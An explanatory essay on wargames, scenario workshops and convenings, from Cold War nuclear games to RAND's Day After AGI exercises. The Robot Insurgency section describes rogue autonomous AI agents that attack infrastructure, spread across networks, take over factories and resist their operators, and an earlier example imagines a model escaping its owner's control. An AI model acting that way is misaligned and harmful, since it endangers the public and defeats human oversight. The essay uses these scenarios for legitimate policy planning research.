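# Wargames, workshops and convenings as methods for exploring AI national security futures

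## What wargames, tabletop exercises, workshops and convenings are

Wargames, tabletop exercises, scenario workshops and policy convenings are ways for groups to think about events that have not happened. A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people's decisions shape what happens next. The other three have some but not all of its features. Military staffs have long used such methods to think about war. Since at least 2017, researchers have also used them to explore what governments and companies might do on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do every intellectual task a human can, at least as well.

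Researchers can compare past banking crises or epidemics, but there are no past AGI crises to study. A government that waits for the first one will have to write its policy during it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on one series of exercises at the research organisation RAND, calls AGI hypothetical and notes that experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Some definitions require a system to match people at every intellectual task, while others depend on how fast it could surpass them. The RAND team expects the United States to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, because the effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. That is a reasonable guess, and it supports the use of games, which at least let officials rehearse. Games also suit a problem whose structure nobody knows yet, because the players' choices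 and arguments show researchers which factors matter and how they connect. The method is now common. RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### The formats

There is no generally agreed definition of a wargame. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) collects several. Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming*, the standard text, requires a model of warfare and players who represent opposing sides. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has a looser definition, which requires a conflict or competition in which people make decisions and then respond to the consequences, in a setting where they can safely fail. The choice of definition affects which AI exercises count as wargames. If all the players sit on the same committee and the adversary is a runaway computer program,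 the exercise can meet NATO's definition but not Perla's.

The NATO definition requires human players who make decisions, learn what those decisions led to, and then have to deal with the consequences. Something must also make the decisions hard, such as an opponent, a shortage of money or a gap in the intelligence, which the handbook calls friction. If software makes the decisions, the handbook classes the event as computer-assisted analysis, which would rule out the crisis games that researchers now run with language models as all the players.

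*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sizes of game. A decision game takes an hour or two. The facilitator gives participants a short prompt, asks what they would do, and then questions them about their reasons. Their answers usually don't change how the scenario unfolds. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, but the facilitator can often run it alone, including deciding the outcome of each action. A full-scale wargame lasts several days, sometimes more than a week, and may need a year of planning and a large staff. Longer games yield finer detail, but a ministry that wants a rough overview of a new problem may learn more from six short sessions than from one long one.

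Whether participants' choices change what they face next is a better guide to an event's format than its length. Choices have this effect in wargames but mostly do not in decision games. Tabletop exercises vary, and some are close to structured discussions. They also vary in length. RAND's tabletop exercises on AGI take two hours, while Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*, which follows the American homeland-security scheme, gives four to eight hours for a tabletop exercise and lists "game" as a separate type.

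Participants in a scenario workshop write descriptions of possible futures, compare them, or ask what policy would hold up in all of them, rather than taking turns. Each scenario is meant to be plausible, and is not a forecast unless its authors say so. The workshop produces a document. The practice began at RAND in the late 1940s, where, according to the magazine strategy+business, the young defence analyst Herman Kahn started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. In 1965 the oil company Shell set up a long-term planning activity based on Kahn's method, according to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023). When the oil shock came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through something like it, without knowing the date, and the firm came through better than its competitors. Pierre Wack, one of Shell's planners,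 became the best-known practitioner, and his 1985 articles made the technique popular in business. Most scenario work still follows the Shell school, which relies on informed judgement about what could plausibly cause what and attaches no probabilities. Shell's success is weak evidence that the method works, particularly since nobody has counted the firms whose scenarios missed.

A policy convening has even less structure. It is a meeting, workshop or dialogue at which selected people exchange views, often off the record. An organiser might bring officials and AI company staff together for a day to discuss who should call whom if a model escapes its owner's control. Participants speak as themselves, there may be no scenario, and they may not write anything down. Organisers often include a game in a convening, playing in the morning and discussing policy in the afternoon, so one event can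 belong to two formats.

Formal game theory has little in common with these methods beyond the word "game". Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, call it the science of interactive decision making and date it to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorist writes down the players, the moves open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of moves, then works out mathematically which combination is stable, without anyone playing the game.

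Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI this way, starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose each country can either cooperate or sabotage the other's AI programme:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
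| **US sabotages** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States scores 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation if China cooperates, and 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation if China sabotages. Sabotage therefore scores higher whatever China does, and the same holds for China. Root's single-round model ends in mutual sabotage, with each country scoring 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Adding AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Adding dangers that build up over time, such as AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, can create conditions for cooperation.

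All of that follows from the payoffs, and anyone who repeats the derivation will get the same answer. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that a wargame, unlike a simple matrix game, has a state, meaning a world that carries over from one move to the next. A wargame also has players who may do things the payoff table doesn't include. The person playing China might offer to buy the American company, or might misread the situation entirely. Such surprises are a large part of a wargame's purpose, and they are also why no two runs (playings with different groups) turn out the same.

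### One move, followed through a turn

In a hypothetical game about a stolen AI model, the roles are split among three teams: six people play the American president's security advisers, a second team plays the Chinese leadership, and a third plays an American AI company. Each team has a goal and a sheet of background facts. The advisers' goal is to stop the theft from becoming a war. Each turn takes forty minutes and represents a week.

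The organisers open the second turn with new information, which gamers call an inject. Copies of the company's newest model are running on rented servers in three countries, and nobody knows who put them there. The organisers deliberately limit the advisers to two actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a similar cap in their own game as a way to make attention scarce. The advisers write on their turn sheet that the United States will press all three governments to switch the servers off. In another room, the company team has secretly decided to leave the copies running and trace whoever is using them. Neither team knows what the other has written, because both must commit before hearing any results.

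Both sheets go to the adjudicator, the person who decides what the actions lead to. The adjudicator's method can matter as much as the move. An expert might rule, from knowledge of the three governments, that two comply and the third refuses. In a matrix game, the players would argue over the chances, settle on perhaps 60 per cent and roll dice. Under fixed rules, a team with enough diplomatic points would succeed. In some large military games, the move is fed into a computer simulation. The same order could therefore leave the copies running in one country, in all three or in none, so a reader of the final report needs to know which method produced the outcome.

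Suppose the expert rules that two governments comply. The servers in those countries shut down, which also takes a hospital network offline because it rented space in one of the buildings. The company loses the trail it was following. The adjudicator tells each team what it would plausibly know, and in the third turn the advisers must also answer for the hospital outage.

A notetaker has been sitting with the advisers throughout. The turn sheet records only the order, but the notes show that two advisers wanted to wait for the trace and that one asked whether any law allowed the request, which nobody could answer. For games meant to produce analysis, NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends at least one or two such analysts for each team. After the game, players explain what they were trying to do and what they learned in a debrief, or hot-wash. The NATO handbook adds a written survey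 because forceful speakers dominate discussion, as do native speakers in multinational groups. The organisers then write the after-action report. In this case, they could report as an observation that the advisers ordered a shutdown without knowing whether they had the authority. The claim that Washington needs a new legal power would be an inference, which depends on whether the players knew the law as well as real advisers would.

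### Bartels's four types of policy game

Games that look alike to participants can serve quite different kinds of research. In 2020, Ellie Bartels, a policy gaming specialist at RAND, sorted games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works. The organisers might present cyber-defence officials, power-grid engineers and AI researchers with a scenario in which an attack by AI agents is spreading, and record what each group believes will fail first. Most of RAND's exercises on AGI are of this kind.

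An alternative conditions game varies the circumstances to test whether players' decisions change. In an exercise by Smith and colleagues, players facing a massive cyberattack wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so attribution is a good condition to vary. Their exercise gave every group the same scenario. To study the effect of attribution, researchers would tell half the groups that China was responsible and half that an AI was, keep everything else fixed, and compare the groups' decisions.

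In an innovation game, players look for options that nobody has proposed yet. In an AI version, American and Chinese teams could try to invent a way for inspectors to check, without seeing the code, that neither side is secretly training a larger model.

In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard set beforehand. For example, a government's plan might require its agencies to warn power companies within six hours of confirming that an AI has gone rogue. The organisers simulate the crisis, time the warning and record any agency that fails to send it.

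The type of game limits what a sponsor can get from it. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, Bartels advises officials that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while narrower ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Both require further work after the game.

### Four purposes and how to judge them

Bartels's types all concern research, but people also run games for other reasons. NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames into learning and analytic games, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, divides them into games for teaching, exploration and analysis. For AI exercises, it helps to separate four purposes: discovering questions, testing a plan, teaching the players and building relationships among them.

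Reports often don't separate these purposes. Smith and colleagues designed RAND's exercises to find out which issues players struggled with, which capabilities they lacked and which playbooks (prepared response plans) they wanted. On its website, RAND presents the same games as a way to prepare policymakers and test strategies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their game, Intelligence Rising, primarily a teaching tool, but they also draw lessons about AI strategy from 43 runs of it. A game can serve two purposes, but success at one isn't evidence that it succeeds at the other.

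Discovering questions is the least demanding use of a game. One run can be enough, because the game succeeds if it gives the organisers a new question that further study shows was worth asking. It does not matter much whether real officials would have behaved as the players did. For example, a lawyer can now settle the adviser's question about legal authority, even if a real adviser would not have asked it.

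Testing a plan requires far more. The plan and some statement of what would count as failure must be written down before play starts, and the opposing team must be free to break the plan. NATO's handbook warns of sponsors who get the result they want by fielding a weak adversary. A single run teaches the sponsor something important if the plan fails for a reason that would also apply outside the game. But a plan's survival shows only that one group of players failed to break it on one day, and the handbook accordingly says that wargames cannot validate anything by themselves.

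When a game is meant to teach, organisers can measure what players learned by asking them before the game, just after it and some months later what they would do if a model's weights (the files that contain the trained system) were stolen. Enjoyment is weak evidence that a game taught well, because a vivid game can teach a mistake as firmly as a truth. For example, if the adjudicator believes that AI races end in war, players may come to believe it too after experiencing it in the game.

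The fourth purpose is to bring different communities together to share perspectives. RAND's European branch lists this among the uses of its games, and it may be a convening's only aim. The choice of participants matters far more for this purpose than the scenario does. After-action reports are less suited to recording this purpose than the others. An organiser who claims success should be able to show that participants who had not known each other stayed in touch, or that an official later called a company engineer she had met at the event.

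## Cold War crisis games and the origin of the Day After exercise

Researchers can check the nuclear crisis games of the Cold War against later events, which is not yet possible for AGI exercises. The United States went on to bomb North Vietnam, Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many of the game records are now public. RAND's Day After AGI exercises take their name and basic method from a nuclear exercise of the early 1990s.

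### How RAND built the political game

In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both built simulations to study how nuclear weapons would change war and international politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in play, while the social scientists held back. The outcome evidently depended a great deal on who was playing and how they had set up the game, so either division's results alone would have given a badly incomplete picture.

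Most later crisis games descend from the social scientists' version. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes the procedure, which RAND's Social Science Division had spent five years developing. Regional specialists played the governments of particular countries and submitted their moves in writing. Referees ruled on whether a government could do what its player proposed, and they added events outside anyone's control, such as the death of a leader. The game had few formal rules, and it had no scores because nobody could assign a point value to an outcome such as a treaty.

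Goldhamer and Speier thought such games were useful for education and for finding research problems. They also thought a game could test a strategy before it was tried in practice. That claim is much bolder, because a strategy that fails in a game may have failed only in the referees' opinion. Goldhamer and Speier listed variations in the game's form and content that researchers ought to try, so they knew the design might be affecting the results.

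A designer can vary the players' instructions. Schelling's *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* explains that organisers may tell someone who represents a country to act as that country would, or as it ought to. A Soviet team's decision to back down is a forecast under the first instruction and advice under the second, and a later reader who doesn't know the instruction cannot tell which.

Outsiders still found such games eccentric. Bloomfield remarked in *Political Gaming*, a 1959 lecture at the US Army War College, that people raised their eyebrows at grown men playing them. Within a few years, the players included the director of the CIA.

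### Schelling's games for officials

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, did more than anyone to bring these games to officials and explain their purpose. Mises Wire, an opinion site, mentions in an article attacking game theory that Schelling ran nuclear games over two weekends during the 1961 Berlin crisis for Kennedy administration officials and consultants, including Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy.

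A participant in Cold War crisis games described them in an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The scenario brought a red team and a blue team to a point where someone had to make a drastic decision. It often began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops moved in, leaving the American, British and French garrisons in Berlin, perhaps 12,000 soldiers, cut off. Each team then tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. A control team monitored both and fed them misinformation to make them more aggressive.

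The organisers of the first game had meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and missiles, because they expected the war to go nuclear almost at once. Over many games, however, hardly anything happened there. One participant's explanation was that senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in play, and that they expected the same caution from the Soviets. That expectation weakens the finding. If Americans assume that the Soviets are cautious, Americans playing the Soviet side will act cautiously too, and their restraint is not evidence of how Moscow would behave.

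Some of the smaller lessons were more solid. Players found that the speed of a response often mattered more than its size. A platoon might be enough within 24 hours, but if none was ready, the job soon needed a company. Another game, with American, British, French and German players, tested an agreement that divided a crisis into three stages and fixed in advance what the allies would do in each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the players had stopped arguing about what to do next and were using the same arguments to dispute which stage they were in. Playbooks with agreed triggers are likely to lead to similar disputes.

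Schelling made his general case for games in *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987). He wrote that games hold people's attention, and that a player cast as a Russian leader or a terrorist can criticise his own agency with little risk. He thought an analyst could in principle reach the same insights without a game, with one exception. Under what he called an impossibility theorem, a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", but an opponent can supply them. For example, a blue team that thinks its troop movement is plainly defensive may discover that red took it for an attack. Blue's players could not have discovered this by thinking alone, because they already knew what they had meant.

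The argument is sound but narrow in scope, because it depends on an opponent who thinks differently. Two teams of colleagues from the same building may share most of their blind spots. The blue team also learns only that someone could misread the movement. That is worth knowing, but the team needs other evidence to judge how likely a misreading is.

### SIGMA and Proud Prophet

The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran the SIGMA games on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. The two games of 1964 are the most important because they came before President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North or sent combat units to the South. The agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers the first, held on 6–9 April. That game ran for two moves with three teams of about fifteen people, and the control team decided outcomes by its own judgement.

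In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs its wargaming research, said that an action group of colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians met daily and made recommendations to principals, who met less often. The principals in 1964 included Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, and John McCone, the director of the CIA. McGeorge Bundy, by then national security adviser, gave his "OK" to playing in the September game in reply to a note from an aide, W.Y. Smith (*SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*).

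In both games, the sides escalated by answering each other with slightly stronger moves. These "nibbling strategies", as players in the second game called them, did not work. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported that General Earle Wheeler, who led the team playing North Vietnam in late summer, answered American bombing by sending more troops into the South. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found much the same pattern throughout the series, although the players, rules and scenarios changed. As early as 1962, the red team had explained that it meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

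Events bore this out. Johnson began sustained bombing in 1965, Hanoi did not give in, and Saigon fell ten years later. It is harder to say how much credit the method deserves. The most impressive thing in the record is Wheeler's refusal to yield, which was a real decision by a senior soldier who had put himself in Hanoi's place. But the control team decided how much the bombing hurt, so in 1964 nobody could have used the game alone to refute LeMay's complaint that the games gave too little weight to airpower. SIGMA is also famous because it came true, so to learn whether crisis games forecast well, a historian would have to score the whole archive, including the forgotten games.

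The warnings did enter the policy debate. Schneider and Ganz report that McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both wrote that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk to ask why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown them ineffective. In October, William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, circulated a 42-page paper with five options for Vietnam. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these exchanges, the paper did not attempt to answer all of Ball's arguments.

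It is unclear whether the president ever saw the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they went further than Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Kempster thought President Johnson had probably read them. His main source was Robert H. Johnson, the State Department official who had led a larger study that included the game, and who said he had been assured that people at the highest levels read his report. An article on the period, held in the CIA's records, describes policymakers as ignoring estimates and game outcomes that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing.

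McNamara dismissed the games for putting human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Robert Johnson's explanation is more useful to anyone who designs such exercises. Policymakers knew that their plan had failed in a game, but they went ahead because they had nothing to replace it with. Johnson's committee doubted that bombing would work but could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a Communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement that was likely to lead to one.

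Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, has the opposite reputation. The best-known account is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, participated in secret, and the players worked from actual American war plans. The American team tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviets to stop. The Soviet team hit back harder, and the game ended in a general nuclear war with half a billion dead in the first exchanges. In Bracken's view, the game discredited limited nuclear war among the officials who had been planning for it, and the Reagan administration's talk of fighting such wars faded afterwards.

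Proud Prophet may have changed planning, but the public evidence is thin. The Pentagon has blacked out much of the declassified report, so outsiders cannot follow the moves or see how the adjudicators reached their rulings. The timing also makes the game's influence hard to isolate. Ronald Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Later in 1983, officials also had to consider a war scare over a NATO exercise. Showing that the game changed planning would require a document like Ball's letter to Rusk, in which an official cites the game as a reason for changing a plan. Without one, the claim rests largely on participants' recollections.

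### Nuclear restraint in the archives

A researcher can avoid the problem of famous cases by studying many games at once. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined declassified records of 26 political-military games in which American officials and experts faced the possibility of nuclear war. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

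This agrees with history. Ludvik (2019) observes in *Article Review 120* that the answer to the question in Pauly's title has been an almost unqualified no. But the agreement is a weak test, because there has been no nuclear use since 1945 and any method that always predicted restraint would score perfectly. Pauly's evidence about officials' reasons is worth more, because the archives record them arguing over whether to use nuclear weapons, which no president since Truman has ordered.

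This kind of evidence depends on detailed records. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that stenographers took down the games of the 1960s verbatim, which is why historians can read LeMay's talk of bombing the enemy back into the Stone Age. By the 1980s and 1990s, most organisers kept only summaries, which were written with the sponsor in mind and left out embarrassing remarks. Scholars who want to repeat Pauly's study on more recent games will often lack the records they need.

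The restraint may also be specific to the people who played. When Schneider's team ran one nuclear game with both NATO and South American participants, the South American officers were more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear forces early. She suggests this was because they had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability. The SIGMA players often referred back to the Cuban missile crisis, and some of McNamara's civilian staff had absorbed Schelling's ideas, as Schneider recounts in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*. Players in an AGI exercise have no such shared theory or memory of a narrow escape, so Pauly's finding gives little reason to expect them to be as careful.

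### The argument inside RAND

RAND's own staff disagreed about what these games proved. In 1964, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued over the method in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, by Averch and Lavin, compared escalation in three experimental games with escalation in real crises that same year. Levine thought the dispute was still relevant 27 years later, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), and republished it as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

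Levine criticized the games on three grounds. He feared that players would come to think a scenario probable simply because playing it had made it more vivid than the scenarios they had not played. He also objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", meaning invented events handled by players who do not resemble the leaders they stand in for. Finally, he warned that if a game report contains a sentence that looks like a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so ...".

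Jones defended the scenarios. He advised designers to start from current news and add only future equipment, since most disputes last. His examples were the Arab–Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, both of which led to war within ten years. This method works when politics change slowly and the designer can guess the equipment, but with AGI nobody can guess the equipment.

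Schelling offered a narrower and stronger defence of games, reserving the word for exercises in which at least two separate groups make decisions without knowing each other's plans. He argued that only this arrangement produces real bluffs, threats and misunderstandings. His analogy was a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it cannot judge how hard the face is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. A government can likewise test whether a warning is clear by sending it to a team that did not write it.

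This answers the charge that games are useless, but not Levine's point about evidence. One misreading shows that a message can fail, which is reason enough to rewrite it, but doesn't show how often it would fail. Levine feared that officials would believe games too readily, but in the same year the officials who played SIGMA were too reluctant to believe it.

### The Day After method

By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the US Air Force wanted to know how Washington would deal with new nuclear powers. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the exercise RAND developed in response. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president, in a meeting like those officials hold just before the National Security Council convenes. They worked through three steps, each ending with a decision memo to the president.

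The first step was "the day of", when a crisis upset the nuclear status quo, such as a hostile state brandishing a new weapon. In the second, "the day after", someone had used such a weapon. The third step went back months or years to "the day before", and the group discussed what the government could do now to make the disaster less likely or less damaging. This order was clever because participants discussed prevention only after they had struggled with the consequences of neglecting it.

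The RAND team had considered and rejected several other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and percentages from a questionnaire would have looked more precise than they were. In a two-sided game, runs might diverge, making the groups hard to compare, and running the game would distract the researchers from observing. The team therefore gave every group the same crisis at each step, regardless of what the group had decided in the previous one. This made the groups' answers comparable, but the exercise was no longer a game by Schelling's definition, and it lost the misunderstandings between opponents that he valued most.

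The exercises used four scenarios: a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an ally in Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. The 239 participants, some of whom took part more than once, came from the Pentagon, Congress, the State Department, research institutes and the press. The team chose them for breadth and did not claim that the sample was random. The two largest contingents came from RAND (39) and the Air Staff (32), which together supplied 42 of the 79 participants in the Korean exercise. Their large share is a reason for caution about the claim, in a report sponsored by the Air Force, that air power is "uniquely suited" to the missions ahead.

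Many participants thought that a large nuclear arsenal no longer benefited the United States on balance. Most leaned towards military engagement in Korea and the Middle East, preferably without nuclear weapons, and towards staying out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. Millot and colleagues claimed to have found the main schools of thought that would dominate debate in Washington in the near future, though they claimed no statistical weight for their findings.

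The exercises identified the policy options fairly well but predicted poorly which would prevail. For the Soviet arsenal, the groups discussed moving all the weapons to Russia, sharing control among the republics, or accepting several new nuclear states. They noted that Ukraine might ask for security guarantees before it disarmed. Ukraine did ask, received weaker assurances instead in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, and sent its warheads to Russia. Another school of thought favoured "virtual abolition", in which the major powers would keep only a handful of weapons, partly because it assumed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was doomed. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, and virtual abolition never became American policy.

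Molander and his colleagues soon applied the method to cyberwar. In *The Day After... in Cyberspace*, which RAND ran in 1995, a crisis in the Persian Gulf included attacks on the computer networks that the American armed forces and economy relied on. The exercise kept the same three steps and changed only the scenario. Participants now had to ask who was attacking and which part of the government was in charge. Participants in RAND's AGI exercises have faced the same questions.

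The Day After method is appealing partly because busy people can take part with little effort. Each SIGMA game took nearly 1,000 hours of work to design and run, and even then the principals attended only some of the meetings. Participants in a Day After exercise have no rules to learn and no opponent's move to wait for. They read a briefing, argue around a table and agree on a memo, as senior officials already do in their jobs. Organisers can therefore fit the exercise into half a day, or even two hours, and repeat it with many groups. However, officials in a two-hour exercise have only what they already know, whereas SIGMA's principals had an action group working up options for them between meetings. The notes therefore record the officials' first reactions rather than the advice that a fully staffed government would give.

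## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs a series called Infinite Potential, which uses a two-hour version of the Day After exercise to explore crises that advanced AI might cause. In its scenarios, AI agents attack the world's infrastructure, China starts a crash programme to build AGI, an AI-generated virus sets off a pandemic, or AI disrupts the economy.

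Smith and colleagues expect crises to drive most American policy on AGI, so they prioritize contingency planning over legislation. Agencies can draft plans and build capabilities that would help in several kinds of crisis.

Planning for a crisis is hard to separate from legislating, because some of the preparation that players ask for is likely to need a law that Congress would have to pass beforehand. In one scenario, players wanted robots to have built-in off-switches and private network owners to hand over information about an attack. Manufacturers and network owners might not do these things unless the law required it.

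### How a run works

Ten to 16 people sit around a table for two hours, with no preparation. In the national security version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of a position, such as Treasury secretary, but need not imitate anyone who has held it. Other groups take part as themselves and draw on their own experience.

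In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and they can ask questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options their imaginary staffs have drafted, and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse. The players get another briefing, discuss what to recommend, and review their earlier advice. Some runs end with backcasting, in which the players work backwards from the disaster to what might have prevented or softened it. Backcasting was a fixed part of RAND's exercises in the 1990s.

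The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that politics, technology and the weak points in computer networks are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies a change. This resembles William Jones's 1964 approach of combining current news with future equipment. The short horizon limits how wrong the guess about equipment can be. However, the attackers get next year's AI while the defences change little. A world with AI agents that can seize factories might also have AI agents guarding them, so players may overestimate how unprepared they would be.

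Players' decisions do not affect the scenario, because RAND writes both turns in advance and there is no opposing team or adjudicator. In one scenario, players discussed using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, against a rogue AI, but nobody had to decide whether the weapons would stop the AI or only cause a blackout in a city. The exercises can therefore show what informed people would want to do and what they think they lack, but not whether any of it would work.

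### How notes become issues, capabilities and playbooks

A dedicated notetaker sorts the discussion into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are judgements that the players' advice depends on, and players often disagree about them. Capabilities are things the players want the government to be able to do, and playbooks are plans they want to have ready. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report.

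In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which involves a cyberattack on machines, players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down all its networked robots, vehicles and control systems, and they asked whether it could switch off only the riskiest. The analysts recorded this as a key issue. They inferred that the government would need to know which systems were in use and how to work with the companies that owned them. They listed targeted shutdown as a capability, and a plan for doing it without catastrophic harm to residents as a playbook.

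The analysts add their own judgment at each step. The notetakers record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state, so an entry in the final list may be a player's request or an analyst's inference. Smith and colleagues often mark the inferred needs by writing that a discussion "implied" them. They also report whether a point came up in one run, two or all of them, but not how many people in the room agreed with it.

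The three headings also favour the conclusion that governments must develop crisis tools and plans long before a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the centre's research, presents this as a common finding. It is probably true, but an exercise that puts people in an emergency and records what they wish they had is almost bound to produce it. The format has no heading for preparations that players considered a waste of money. Giving players a budget would help, because if they had to pay for off-switches out of the money for backup power, the notes would show which they valued more.

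### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The researchers wanted one scenario to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks by states and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot easily be stopped. They reasoned that a rogue AI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first, so the two dangers might require many of the same preparations.

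The first turn opens after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate.

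In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

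China's role makes these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to help it close down infected networks. It could not safely do a little of each either, because even a small mobilisation might convince Beijing that the request for help was a trick. This is the best-supported finding in Smith and colleagues' report. It does not depend much on who was playing, because anyone can check the reasoning and real cabinet members would face the same conflict.

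The exercise could not show the consequences of a wrong guess. A group that advised military action against China in the first turn would learn in the second that an AI was to blame. It could then recommend working with Beijing as though nothing had happened, because there was no Chinese team to respond. A game with separate teams, the only kind Schelling thought deserved to be called a game, would be much better for studying these consequences.

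Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre does not fully fit the "no-regret" label, because it also cuts off any hospital or bank that relies on it. The players themselves asked for better estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures.

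In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but the players were unsure how. Every group also thought cooperation with China would be vital, and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand so that both sides would already understand the threat. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. Cooperation and deterrence can coexist, as they did between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, but an official would need to know which to prioritize if they conflicted.

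Other requests conflict more directly. At least some players in every run argued that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks, so they wanted a playbook for developing and deploying defensive AI during the crisis. That work would need data centres, some of which the players also wanted to isolate. The list of capabilities and playbooks includes both requests but no way to reconcile them. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

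Perhaps the most useful observation came up in only one of the four runs. Players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Most second-turn plans relied on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society, and officials might have no trustworthy way to reach them. The observation is useful even though the other three groups missed it, because engineers can now check which emergency links depend on the public network.

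The four groups were very different from one another:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **All** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

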